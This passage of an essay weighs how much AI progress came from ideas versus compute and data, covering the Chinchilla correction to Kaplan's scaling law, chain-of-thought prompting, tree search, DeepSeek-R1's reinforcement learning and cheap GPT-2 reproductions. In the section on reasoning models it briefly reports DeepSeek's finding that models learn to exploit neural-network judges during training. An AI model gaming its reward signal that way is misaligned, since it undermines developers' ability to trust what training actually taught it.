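| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 | 1.2 |

Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, used about 70% more compute than Gopher, yet the equation predicts almost the same loss for both. The ratios in the last column are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues mention a 2024 refit of the same DeepMind runs that puts the unavoidable loss at 1.8 instead of 1.69, and a change like that could alter the ratios by a factor of two.

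### How the first rule went wrong

Kaplan and colleagues were careful researchers with a lot of data, and their mistake was not obvious. It came mostly from using small networks, which exaggerated the effects of two reasonable choices.

One choice was to leave out the embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each vocabulary entry into numbers the network can use. Kaplan and colleagues omitted them because the trends then looked much cleaner. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, that table can hold most of a small network's parameters. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) report in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that Kaplan's method of counting misses 93.5% of the parameters in a network of 5.2 million, but only 8.4% in one of 902 million. From the smaller network to the larger, the full count grows 174-fold, while Kaplan's count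 grows about 2,500-fold. Anyone using Kaplan's count would therefore think the best network size rises much faster with compute than it does.

Pearce and Song (2024) tested this explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They assumed that Chinchilla's law was true, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and looked only at small networks. The result was close to Kaplan's rule.

The other choice was the length of the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the network's adjustments grow gradually from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps for nearly every network, which at their usual settings took about 1.6 billion tokens. By Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 5 million parameters should train on only about 100 million tokens, so the warm-up would be about 16 times as long as the ideal run. On a small budget, only a very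 small network could finish the warm-up and still have time to learn. This made the best size for small budgets look smaller than it was, which again made the trend too steep.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected a different cause. The adjustments usually get gradually smaller towards the end of training, and Kaplan's team had set this reduction to last about 130 billion tokens for every network. They estimated the result of a shorter run from the loss partway through a long one, when the adjustments were still large, so the loss was higher than a properly finished short run would have reached. Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the later research lists small networks, uncounted embeddings and the fixed warm-up as the causes, but not this one.

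The field's habits also helped hide the error. If nearly every large model trains on 300 billion tokens, comparing those models can't show what a trillion tokens would do. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) illustrates the problem by fitting Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Kaplan's formula explained on average only half of the variation in loss, while Chinchilla's explained 78%.

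### When the error began to matter

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says the correction took until 2022 probably because the error cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required an expensive set of experiments.

The figures support the first reason. The table applies the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues used for the two rules to four budgets, assuming Chinchilla's equation gives the true loss.

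| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0× |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 650 million parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2× |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |
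| 10<sup>23</sup> | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7.3× |

In the range that Kaplan and colleagues mostly tested, the two rules give nearly the same split. They diverge only at compute budgets that few laboratories had before 2020, so someone who had discovered the correct split five years earlier would have gained almost nothing from it.

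The gains in the table are larger than what laboratories lost, because the builders of the largest models didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and for Gopher's, roughly 750 billion and 120 billion. Both models were less than half that size and were trained on more text. Kaplan and colleagues had remarked that researchers typically train smaller networks for longer than is most efficient, because of the limits of their hardware. Laboratories seem to have avoided part of the mistake because of those limits.

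Byrnes also suggests that researchers found the error fairly soon after it became important, which is a little generous. By the fitted equation, GPT-3 was already wasting about two thirds of its compute in May 2020, but Chinchilla didn't appear until March 2022. In between, several companies trained very large models without running the experiments, though they could have afforded them.

DeepMind's second analysis used nine compute budgets that add up to about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. If the team trained ten sizes of network at each budget, the analysis took about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 10% of Gopher's compute, and the other runs would have added to that. A better split could have saved about three quarters of Gopher's compute, so the experiments were clearly worthwhile for a laboratory planning another run of that size. A laboratory whose largest run used 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would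 have needed 500 times that much compute to learn how to reduce the run's compute by a sixth.

The later research weakens the second reason, though. Porian and colleagues reproduced both laws using networks with no more than 902 million parameters, all within the range that Kaplan had studied. Once they corrected the flaws, they got the near-equal split from these small networks. So although DeepMind found the error with a large sweep, OpenAI could probably have found it in 2020 with the compute it had already used. But it would have needed a reason to suspect the parameter count and the warm-up, whereas Porian and colleagues already knew that something was wrong.

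### Was it the idea or the data?

In the 2023 LessWrong exchange, one side credited Chinchilla's success to more data, and the other to knowing that more data was needed. DeepMind's records of its training text support the second view in this case. Chinchilla was trained on the same collection as Gopher, in slightly different proportions. The shares that Hoffmann and colleagues report imply that the collection held about 2.3 trillion tokens, roughly eight times as many as Gopher's training run had used. DeepMind could therefore train Chinchilla without new data or more compute, once it had found a better way to use what it had.

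That surplus was temporary. By the same rule, a network as large as GPT-3 needs 3.7 trillion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion. At those sizes, a laboratory that knows the right split still has to find enough text, so the objector is more accurate in describing data as a resource.

In the two years after GPT-3, laboratories with enough compute to try the idea kept increasing the size of their networks instead. This counts against the objector's other claim, that anyone with enough compute would try it. But the objector was right that compute mattered to the discovery, because large budgets made the mistake expensive and so gave DeepMind a reason to look for it.

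### The one-time-gain objection

johnswentworth guessed that Chinchilla was worth at least a factor of four in compute, which is close to the 3.9 that the fitted equation gives for Gopher. A commenter objected that discovering the right split was a one-time boost, so nobody should expect to keep getting fourfold improvements because of it. The reply was that every algorithmic improvement is a one-time boost.

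The reply is correct that no method can be discovered twice and that steady improvement is always a series of separate gains. But the objection is about whether more gains of this size remain, which the reply leaves open. Chinchilla is a poor basis for expecting them because it corrected a mistake. Fixing a bad split can recover only what the split was wasting, whereas improvements in network design have no such obvious limit. By the fitted equation, Chinchilla was already within a factor of 1.2 of the best possible result for its budget, even though the equation favours a network of only about 40 billion parameters.

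Byrnes thinks this was the only big mistake in how developers set up Transformers. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and this correction, improvements to the core learning method have added less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes better data, which may matter more, and he describes himself as far from expert on the subject.

The advantage of Chinchilla's correction over Kaplan's rule grows with compute even if nobody discovers anything further, as does the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. That growth therefore isn't evidence that more such gains are coming.

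Researchers are still revising the scaling law. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links network size and text. In one test of predictions far outside the fitted range, its errors were about one-sixth as large as those of Chinchilla's formula, while in another the two did about equally well. Better formulas could make the result of a large training run easier to predict. They are unlikely to save much more compute by improving the split between network size and text, because Chinchilla's split was already close to the best one.

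## Step-by-step prompting and reasoning models: simple ideas that need a strong model

In early 2022, Google researchers roughly tripled the scores of some very large language models on school mathematics problems by rewriting the examples in the prompt to show step-by-step working. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, build on the same idea. The accounting used so far is harder to apply to these cases, because the improved system may do far more computing to answer each question.

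### Writing out the steps

An ordinary prompt gives the model a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to each example. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. Before giving the answer, 11, it explains that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is 11. After eight such examples, a model tends to write out its own steps for the new question. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, needs no further training.

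The table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models solved on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take two to eight steps.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3, later version | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, later version | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
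| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

All models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse when they wrote out steps. Their steps were fluent but illogical, their arithmetic was poor, and some never reached an answer. Size explains only part of the difference, since PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters but LaMDA gained less than 3 at 68 billion. Even the smallest PaLM improved a little on some easier problems.

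PaLM's results give us a real version of the invented four-score table in the first section. Going from the smallest model with ordinary prompts to the largest with chain-of-thought prompts adds 52 points. Chain-of-thought prompting lowers the score by 0.8 points if we add it before switching to the largest model and raises it by 39 if we add it after, so its Shapley value is about 19 points, or 37% of the gain. If we start from the 62-billion-parameter model instead, the prompting adds 20 points before the switch or 39 after, and its share rises to 63%. The method and the final score are the same in both calculations, so the share changes only because we chose a different starting model.

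### Searching among the steps

A chain of thought follows a single line of reasoning, so one early mistake can ruin it. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) let the model explore several lines and drop the bad ones. Their idea of treating problem solving as a search through a tree came from work that Allen Newell and his colleagues began in the 1950s.

The clearest test in "Tree of Thoughts" was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). At each step, GPT-4 proposed calculations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rated each resulting position three times, choosing "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" each time, and the program kept the best five positions. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, compared with 4% using a chain of thought.

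The search needed many more calls to the model. Davidson and colleagues count roughly 280 calls per game, with about 70 positions and four calls for each. Yao and colleagues' own count is about 5,500 generated tokens per game, around 80 times as many as for a single chain of thought.

It also worked much less well with a weaker model. GPT-3.5's score on the same game rose only from 3% to 19%. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, the score was 64%, but it was 31% with the roles reversed, so GPT-3.5's main weakness was proposing good steps. But on a creative writing task, GPT-3.5 with search scored 6.6 out of 10, above GPT-4 answering directly (6.2) and below GPT-4 with a chain of thought (6.9). Search can partly make up for a weaker model on some tasks, though GPT-4 scored the writing.

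### Two compute budgets

johnswentworth counted chain-of-thought prompting as algorithmic progress because it gets better results "by using the same amount of compute differently". That is true of training compute, which doesn't change at all. But a model that writes 100 tokens instead of five does about 20 times as much computing to produce its answer.

Training a model takes far more compute than using it to answer a question. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 100-token answer from a model the size of GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as much as writing about nine billion such answers. At 5,500 tokens per answer, as in the tree search, about 170 million answers would use as much compute as training. The extra compute is therefore negligible for someone who wants a single hard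 problem solved, but significant for a company answering hundreds of millions of questions.

Extra compute at the time of use also doesn't explain the whole gain. Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer instead of a chain of thought. It scored 6.4%, almost the same as with no extra text, compared with 14.3% with a chain of thought. The test is imperfect because the number of dots matched only the length of each problem's equation, which is probably shorter than a full explanation. Putting the explanation after the answer didn't help either. The content of the text before the answer seems to have mattered, as well as its length.

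The Game of 24 allows a closer comparison because Yao and colleagues also generated 100 separate chains of thought per game, using about 6,700 tokens, slightly more than the search. The search solved 74% of games, while at least one chain was correct in 49%. The search therefore made better use of a similar amount of text, even though the chains needed only one correct answer in 100 attempts. But the reported cost was $0.74 a game for the search and $0.47 for the chains, so the search may have used more compute than the token counts suggest.

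### Rewarding answers that turn out right

Prompting improves the output of a finished model, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the model. The model attempts problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. The rewards are verifiable if a simple program can check the result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against tests.

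*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a detailed public account. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, and trained an experimental version called R1-Zero by repeating these steps:

1. Give the model a question and ask it to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Generate 16 separate attempts.
3. Reward each attempt for a correct answer and for the right format. No one judges the reasoning.
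4. Compare each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 uses the formula

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward and A determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages it. Suppose one attempt in 16 is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct attempt gets about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. Further terms in the method limit how far the model can change at once.

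DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, which came to about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

This took little compute compared with training the original model. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, generating and training on them would have taken about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or half a percent of the pretraining compute. The average is a guess, but even 30,000 tokens would raise the share to only about 1.5%.

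By that measure, R1-Zero is one of the clearest examples of better results on nearly the same training budget. But its attempts became much longer during training, often reaching thousands of tokens, and performance jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit on their length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Some of the gain therefore came from more compute per answer, and the AIME scores don't show how much.

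### When there is nothing to reinforce

If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, they all earn the same accuracy reward. None is better than the group's average, so the model learns nothing about solving the problem. It can still earn the format reward, but that teaches it only how to lay out an answer.

The table shows how quickly the useful questions disappear as the model gets weaker, assuming the model has the same chance of success on every attempt.

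| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that at least one of 16 succeeds | Useful questions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% | 30 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |

The first row uses DeepSeek-V3-Base's starting score on AIME. At that rate, a run of 10,400 steps would supply about 310,000 useful questions even if the model never improved. A model of the same size that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would use just as much compute per attempt but get only about 530 useful questions. This is a good reason to expect the method's value to depend on the strength of the starting model.

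But the success rate also depends on the questions. A developer can start a weak model on easier ones, generate more attempts or provide hints. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did some of this almost three years before DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and began with about ten worked examples. The model wrote out reasoning for thousands of questions, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers. They trained the original model on that reasoning, used the improved version to generate a new set, and repeated the process.

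STaR discards failed attempts, so the model stops improving once it can't solve any new questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint.

GPT-J at first solved under 1% of two-digit additions and almost none with longer numbers. After 16 rounds, it solved 89.5% of additions with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without written steps. The training problems included one-digit sums, which probably gave it some early correct answers to learn from. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly. With five choices per question, a random guess would be right 20% of the time, so the loop could also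 reward bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues reported that GPT-2 couldn't improve this way even on arithmetic.

### Does the gain grow with scale?

DeepSeek also tried its method on smaller models, with less success. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the small models did better when DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples selected with the help of R1. This is distillation, which raises the question of whose compute to count. The distilled models had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two largest beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller commercial reasoning model, at mathematics and coding.

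So a small model can hold much of the skill even if it can't easily discover it. The small models in Wei and colleagues' tests, by contrast, did worse with written steps, although the distilled models also had better pretraining. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails on small models. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists several descendants of STaR, including rStar-Math, which produced strong gains in small models.

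Forethought expects gains of this kind to grow with scale, but calls the evidence suggestive, with "nothing conclusive". It points to the need for some initial successes and to reports that small models plateau at a much lower level than larger models trained for longer.

It would be hard to measure the gain from reinforcement learning at a series of training budgets, the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and often after other stages, so a large model and a small one may differ in many ways besides size. Much of the method's value may also lie in helping models with problems unlike those they trained on, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Epoch AI adds that developers publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for anyone to establish a trend.

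The apparent need for scale could partly be a need for the right training text, and the published results can't separate the two. "DeepSeek-R1" says that V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, which helped it produce plausible solutions for the later training to select. Some of the web pages it was trained on also contained answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't include them deliberately. A model of the same size from 2020 would have been trained on far less of this material.

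### Would anyone with a strong model have tried it?

In the exchange about Chinchilla, the LessWrong objector argued that an idea deserves little credit if anyone with enough compute would try it. The history of reasoning models supports the claim that others would try it, since the basic idea was public and several groups were working on it. Researchers had trained models on written-out solutions to mathematics problems since 2017. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes "scratchpads" for intermediate calculations, which came before chain-of-thought prompting. STaR appeared two months after the chain-of-thought paper. In June 2023, another commenter in the same LessWrong thread suggested using chains of thought and tree search to produce training data for better models.

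But strong models were available well before anyone showed results like R1's. The later version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues tested could already solve 47% of GSM8K problems by writing out its steps, and PaLM could solve 57%. Either model would have produced plenty of correct attempts to reinforce on problems of that difficulty. Yet OpenAI didn't release o1, the first well-known reasoning model, until late 2024. A lack of correct attempts therefore doesn't explain the delay, although it does explain why GPT-2 failed.

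Part of the explanation may be technical. GPT-3 could handle only about 2,000 tokens at once, far too few for R1-Zero's longer attempts. Developers also had to learn which kind of reward to use. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge R1-Zero's work, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs. R1-Zero also skipped the usual stage of training on human-written answers before reinforcement learning. Its method of comparing attempts within a group, which came from DeepSeek's own research in 2024, removed the need for a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate future rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project as a case study, notes that DeepSeek also recorded two early approaches that failed.

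DeepSeek gives more weight to resources. It concluded that reasoning ability was already latent in the pretrained model and that the key was hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released R1 about a month after V3, which fits this explanation. But by then OpenAI had shown that long reasoning worked, so DeepSeek knew the goal was achievable. Companies may also have tried similar methods earlier and kept the results private, so the time between publications doesn't reliably measure how long the problem took to solve.

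The objector seems right that the basic idea wasn't scarce. Getting it to work took a strong model and a good deal of practical knowledge, some of which researchers could gain only from large experiments that failed.

### What an earlier laboratory could have done

A laboratory with GPT-2's budget would have gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting on math problems like those in GSM8K, where models of about GPT-2's size did worse when they wrote out their steps. The prompting might have worked on GPT-3 in 2020, but Wei and colleagues tested a later version that had probably been trained further to follow instructions, so the original might have gained less.

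Reinforcement learning could probably have improved the largest models of 2022, at least on easier mathematics, since STaR had already improved a much smaller one. It's less likely that reinforcement learning could have produced anything close to R1. An earlier laboratory also couldn't have used distillation to avoid needing a large model, because there was no strong reasoning model to learn from.

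Testing the prompting methods cost almost nothing once someone else had used an enormous amount of compute to train the right model. Wei and colleagues needed eight worked examples and no training runs. Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, and put the cost of the main ones, on the Game of 24 and creative writing, at about $106. But a researcher who could test chain-of-thought prompting only on a small model would have found that it lowered GSM8K scores, and might reasonably have dropped it.

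Reinforcement learning took more compute to investigate, because each trial meant generating and checking many attempts. Researchers could develop parts of the method on small models, as Zelikman and colleagues did. But finding out that simple rewards could raise a model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% required training a model that could already solve some of the problems.

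## Matching GPT-2 for under $100: is better data an idea or a resource?

In most cases so far, data mattered for its quantity, as with ImageNet's million photographs or the extra tokens in Chinchilla's training run. But developers also select text, pay people to write it and generate it with other models. It is harder to say whether a gain from this work comes from an idea or a resource, and a cheap re-creation of GPT-2 is a good example.

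Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, at $8 an hour for each processor. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy reported that nanochat, his open-source project for small language models, could train a model better than GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, for about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). He compared the models on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. By that measure, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

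### Where the 600× might have come from

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes sorts the progress of language models into five kinds:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as the design of the network
- methods that let a model handle longer passages
- optimisations, which make training faster on particular hardware
- better data
- changes such as reasoning, whose benefit is hard to express as a saving in compute

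For nanochat, he uses three of these kinds plus cheaper hardware, and suggests the split might be "something like" the one below, with shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% | Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar rise 30% a year |
| Learning algorithm | 5× | 25% | Byrnes's guess |
| Optimisation | 2.5× | 14% | Byrnes's guess |
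| Better data | 8× | 33% | Byrnes's guess |

The four factors multiply to 600 because Byrnes was looking for a set that would, so the product is no evidence for the individual values. Only the hardware factor has a source, growth of 30% a year, which compounds to 6.3× over seven years. Byrnes says he didn't check the other factors in detail. If the learning algorithm were worth 10× and data only 4×, the product would be the same.

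Even the hardware factor is uncertain. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach, who led the study of LSTMs and Transformers, compared rental prices and peak speeds and got about 11× for 2019 to 2024. But the H100 speed he used applies only to low-precision arithmetic or to networks with a regular pattern of zeros. At the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed, the ratio is about half as large, close to Byrnes's figure.

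Cheaper hardware and optimisation reduce the cost of a training run without reducing the number of operations. If we count only operations, Byrnes's guesses give 5 × 8 = 40×, or about 1.7× a year, and slightly more than half of that comes from data.

### A contest with the data held fixed

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed its history. Every entrant uses eight H100s, trains on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and must reach the same loss on FineWeb text the model hasn't seen. The network can use no more than about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Entrants can change the design, the training rule, the code and the number of training tokens. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time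 from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

None of that gain came from better data, and Gundlach estimates that only about 1.1× came from running the same operations faster. Much of it came from catching up with published research. METR attributes 6.7× to techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0× to techniques they adapted, and 1.6× to techniques they invented.

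The contest gives a reason to doubt Byrnes's split. Nanochat adopted many of the contest's improvements. If they were also worth 30× in nanochat, and hardware was worth 6×, only about 3× would remain for optimisation and data together. But the gains may not transfer fully. Entrants tuned their methods for one small target, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of these methods are unlikely to work at larger scales. However, Gundlach found only slightly smaller gains in a 1.5-billion-parameter network, the size of the full GPT-2.

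Optimisation is just as hard to measure. METR reports that Whitfill and Gundlach both estimate that the number of operations needed for training has fallen by 1.6–1.7× a year since 2019, or roughly 30× in all. Yet Whitfill estimates that training on fixed hardware became 707 times faster, so running the operations faster would have to account for the remaining factor of about 20. Byrnes puts that factor at 2.5×. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, use a rounded 700× as a simple measure of algorithmic progress.

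Gundlach estimated the value of data from Karpathy's earlier copies of GPT-2. According to Karpathy, OpenAI trained the full model on about 100 billion tokens. His copy matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, after fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. That suggests a gain of 3–4×. For the smallest GPT-2, the gain was about 10×.

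But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on a much smaller dataset, repeated about ten times, while Karpathy trained his copies mostly on text that wasn't repeated. Gundlach suspects that better text would give only a 2–4× gain if the amount of text were the same. Training on FineWeb-Edu may also inflate HellaSwag scores, because the dataset and the benchmark contain similar material. Gundlach concluded that the data mattered less than how developers used it.

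### The case that most progress is data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large fraction, though not all, of what people call algorithmic progress. In his experience, few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive impact in recent years. His main examples are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. He says both depend vitally on their datasets. He considers better training rules and refinements to mixture of experts minor by comparison.

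Ho's review for Epoch AI summarises the rest of Millidge's evidence. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages, and now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Microsoft's small Phi models, trained partly on synthetic text, did well for their size. Companies also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells human-written training data, has had over $1 billion in revenue. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning.

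The spending shows that companies expect data to improve their models, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves. Some of the money probably buys data that teaches skills a model could hardly learn from ordinary web text at any compute budget, and a compute-equivalent gain measures those skills poorly.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a more direct test. The experimenters compared the effect of changing the model, from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, with the effect of changing the data, from an imitation of GPT-2's training text to UltraFineWeb, a modern collection. Changing the data made most of the difference, but the experimenters call it "naive" to conclude that work on models mattered much less. The imitation also had only about 9 billion tokens, and UltraFineWeb is far larger, so the test doesn't separate the effect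 of better text from the effect of more text.

Ho thinks Millidge makes the best available case for this position, but he is not sure the numbers support it. Some trend studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. This is a good objection if they succeeded in excluding them. That is hard to know, because synthetic text can get into a dataset by accident, as DeepSeek says happened with its own.

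Byrnes makes a different objection, arguing that better training text does little to lower a model's perplexity on a fixed collection, such as the Wikipedia text in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. If so, better data can't explain much of that study's figure of 2.7× a year. Millidge's argument is more convincing for benchmark scores, especially on specialised subjects for which developers can buy or generate suitable examples.

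The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues offers a little support for Millidge. Most of the gain they estimated came from more efficient use of text rather than of parameters. But a method that learns more from the same text would have the same effect as better text, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

Comparing published models doesn't settle the matter either, because methods and data can both explain the same scores. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two families of models from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as evidence of large gains from methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books.

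### More, chosen, bought or generated

"Better data" can mean several things, and each can arguably be called either a resource or an insight.

Having more text may depend on ideas as well as resources. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected about 240 trillion tokens by the end of 2022, and anyone could download it. Gundlach thinks OpenAI might have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by collecting more text and going over it once. So OpenAI may have lacked both the text and the knowledge that more was worth collecting.

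Choosing text is closer to an insight, because a good filter improves the model while making the dataset smaller. OpenAI's filter for GPT-2 took almost no compute, since it kept web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu, nanochat's dataset in January 2026, took much more. Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. Training Llama 3 took over a thousand times as much compute as training GPT-2, and nanochat's $73 cost doesn't include any of that compute.

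A company that pays mathematicians to write out solutions is buying labour, and a competitor with the same money could buy similar work. That makes expert data a resource, though a different one from compute. Knowing which problems to commission is an insight about AI, while the solutions contain insights about mathematics. Trend studies don't include the experts' pay or hours as an input, so any resulting improvement appears as software progress.

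Text from a stronger model is partly a product of compute, since someone had to train and run that model. Another commenter on Byrnes's post would still call it algorithmic, because better synthetic data comes from better algorithms. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, so its own method produced all its data. But generating those games also took a lot of compute. The same commenter noted that problems written for reinforcement learning were of little use until someone had invented the method, so it is hard to say whether the problems or the method caused more of the progress.

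Whether better data counts as an idea or a resource can change a study's result. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute roughly 10% of progress in computer vision to data, but that share covers only the number of images. If better selection or labelling also helped, that gain is included in their share for algorithms.

### Counting the teacher's compute

DistilBERT is a small version of BERT, an early Google language model. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, which Ho describes as a saving of about thirty to forty times. But DistilBERT was made by distillation, which means it learned from BERT's outputs, so BERT had to be trained first. Training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

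The gain therefore depends on how many small models share the teacher's compute:

| Small models trained from one teacher | Compute per small model, with its share of the teacher's | Gain over training the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 0.97× |
| 10 | 13 | 7.7× |
| 100 | 4 | 25× |
| Teacher's compute left out | 3 | 33× |

The last row suits a company that already has a large model and wants one that is cheaper to run, but not an estimate of how much compute the field needed to produce the small model. Trend studies usually count only the small model's own training, so they record distillation as a large gain in efficiency.

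Distillation also doesn't help a laboratory get further on its largest compute budget, as methods that save compute normally do. Ho notes that if a laboratory has never trained anything with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, distillation can help it match its best model with less compute, but not surpass that model with another 10<sup>25</sup>. He therefore thinks distillation is probably less relevant to the most capable models, though he sees some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

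Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about 3× a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A commenter objected that inventing distillation gives a large gain only once. Byrnes replied that the teacher models keep improving. If one developer distils an older model into 100 billion parameters, another might get the same quality from 40 billion by starting with a newer, better teacher. In this example, the saving grows even though distillation itself hasn't improved. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, but in distillation the extra compute goes into the teacher rather than the model being run.

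### When filtering stops helping

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filters remain useful as compute grows. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept half the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained networks of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, repeating the text when it ran out.

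The unfiltered text gave the worst results of all with little compute but the best with the most compute. Networks with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on filtered text, but only after long training. A network with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on the text most of the filters produced.

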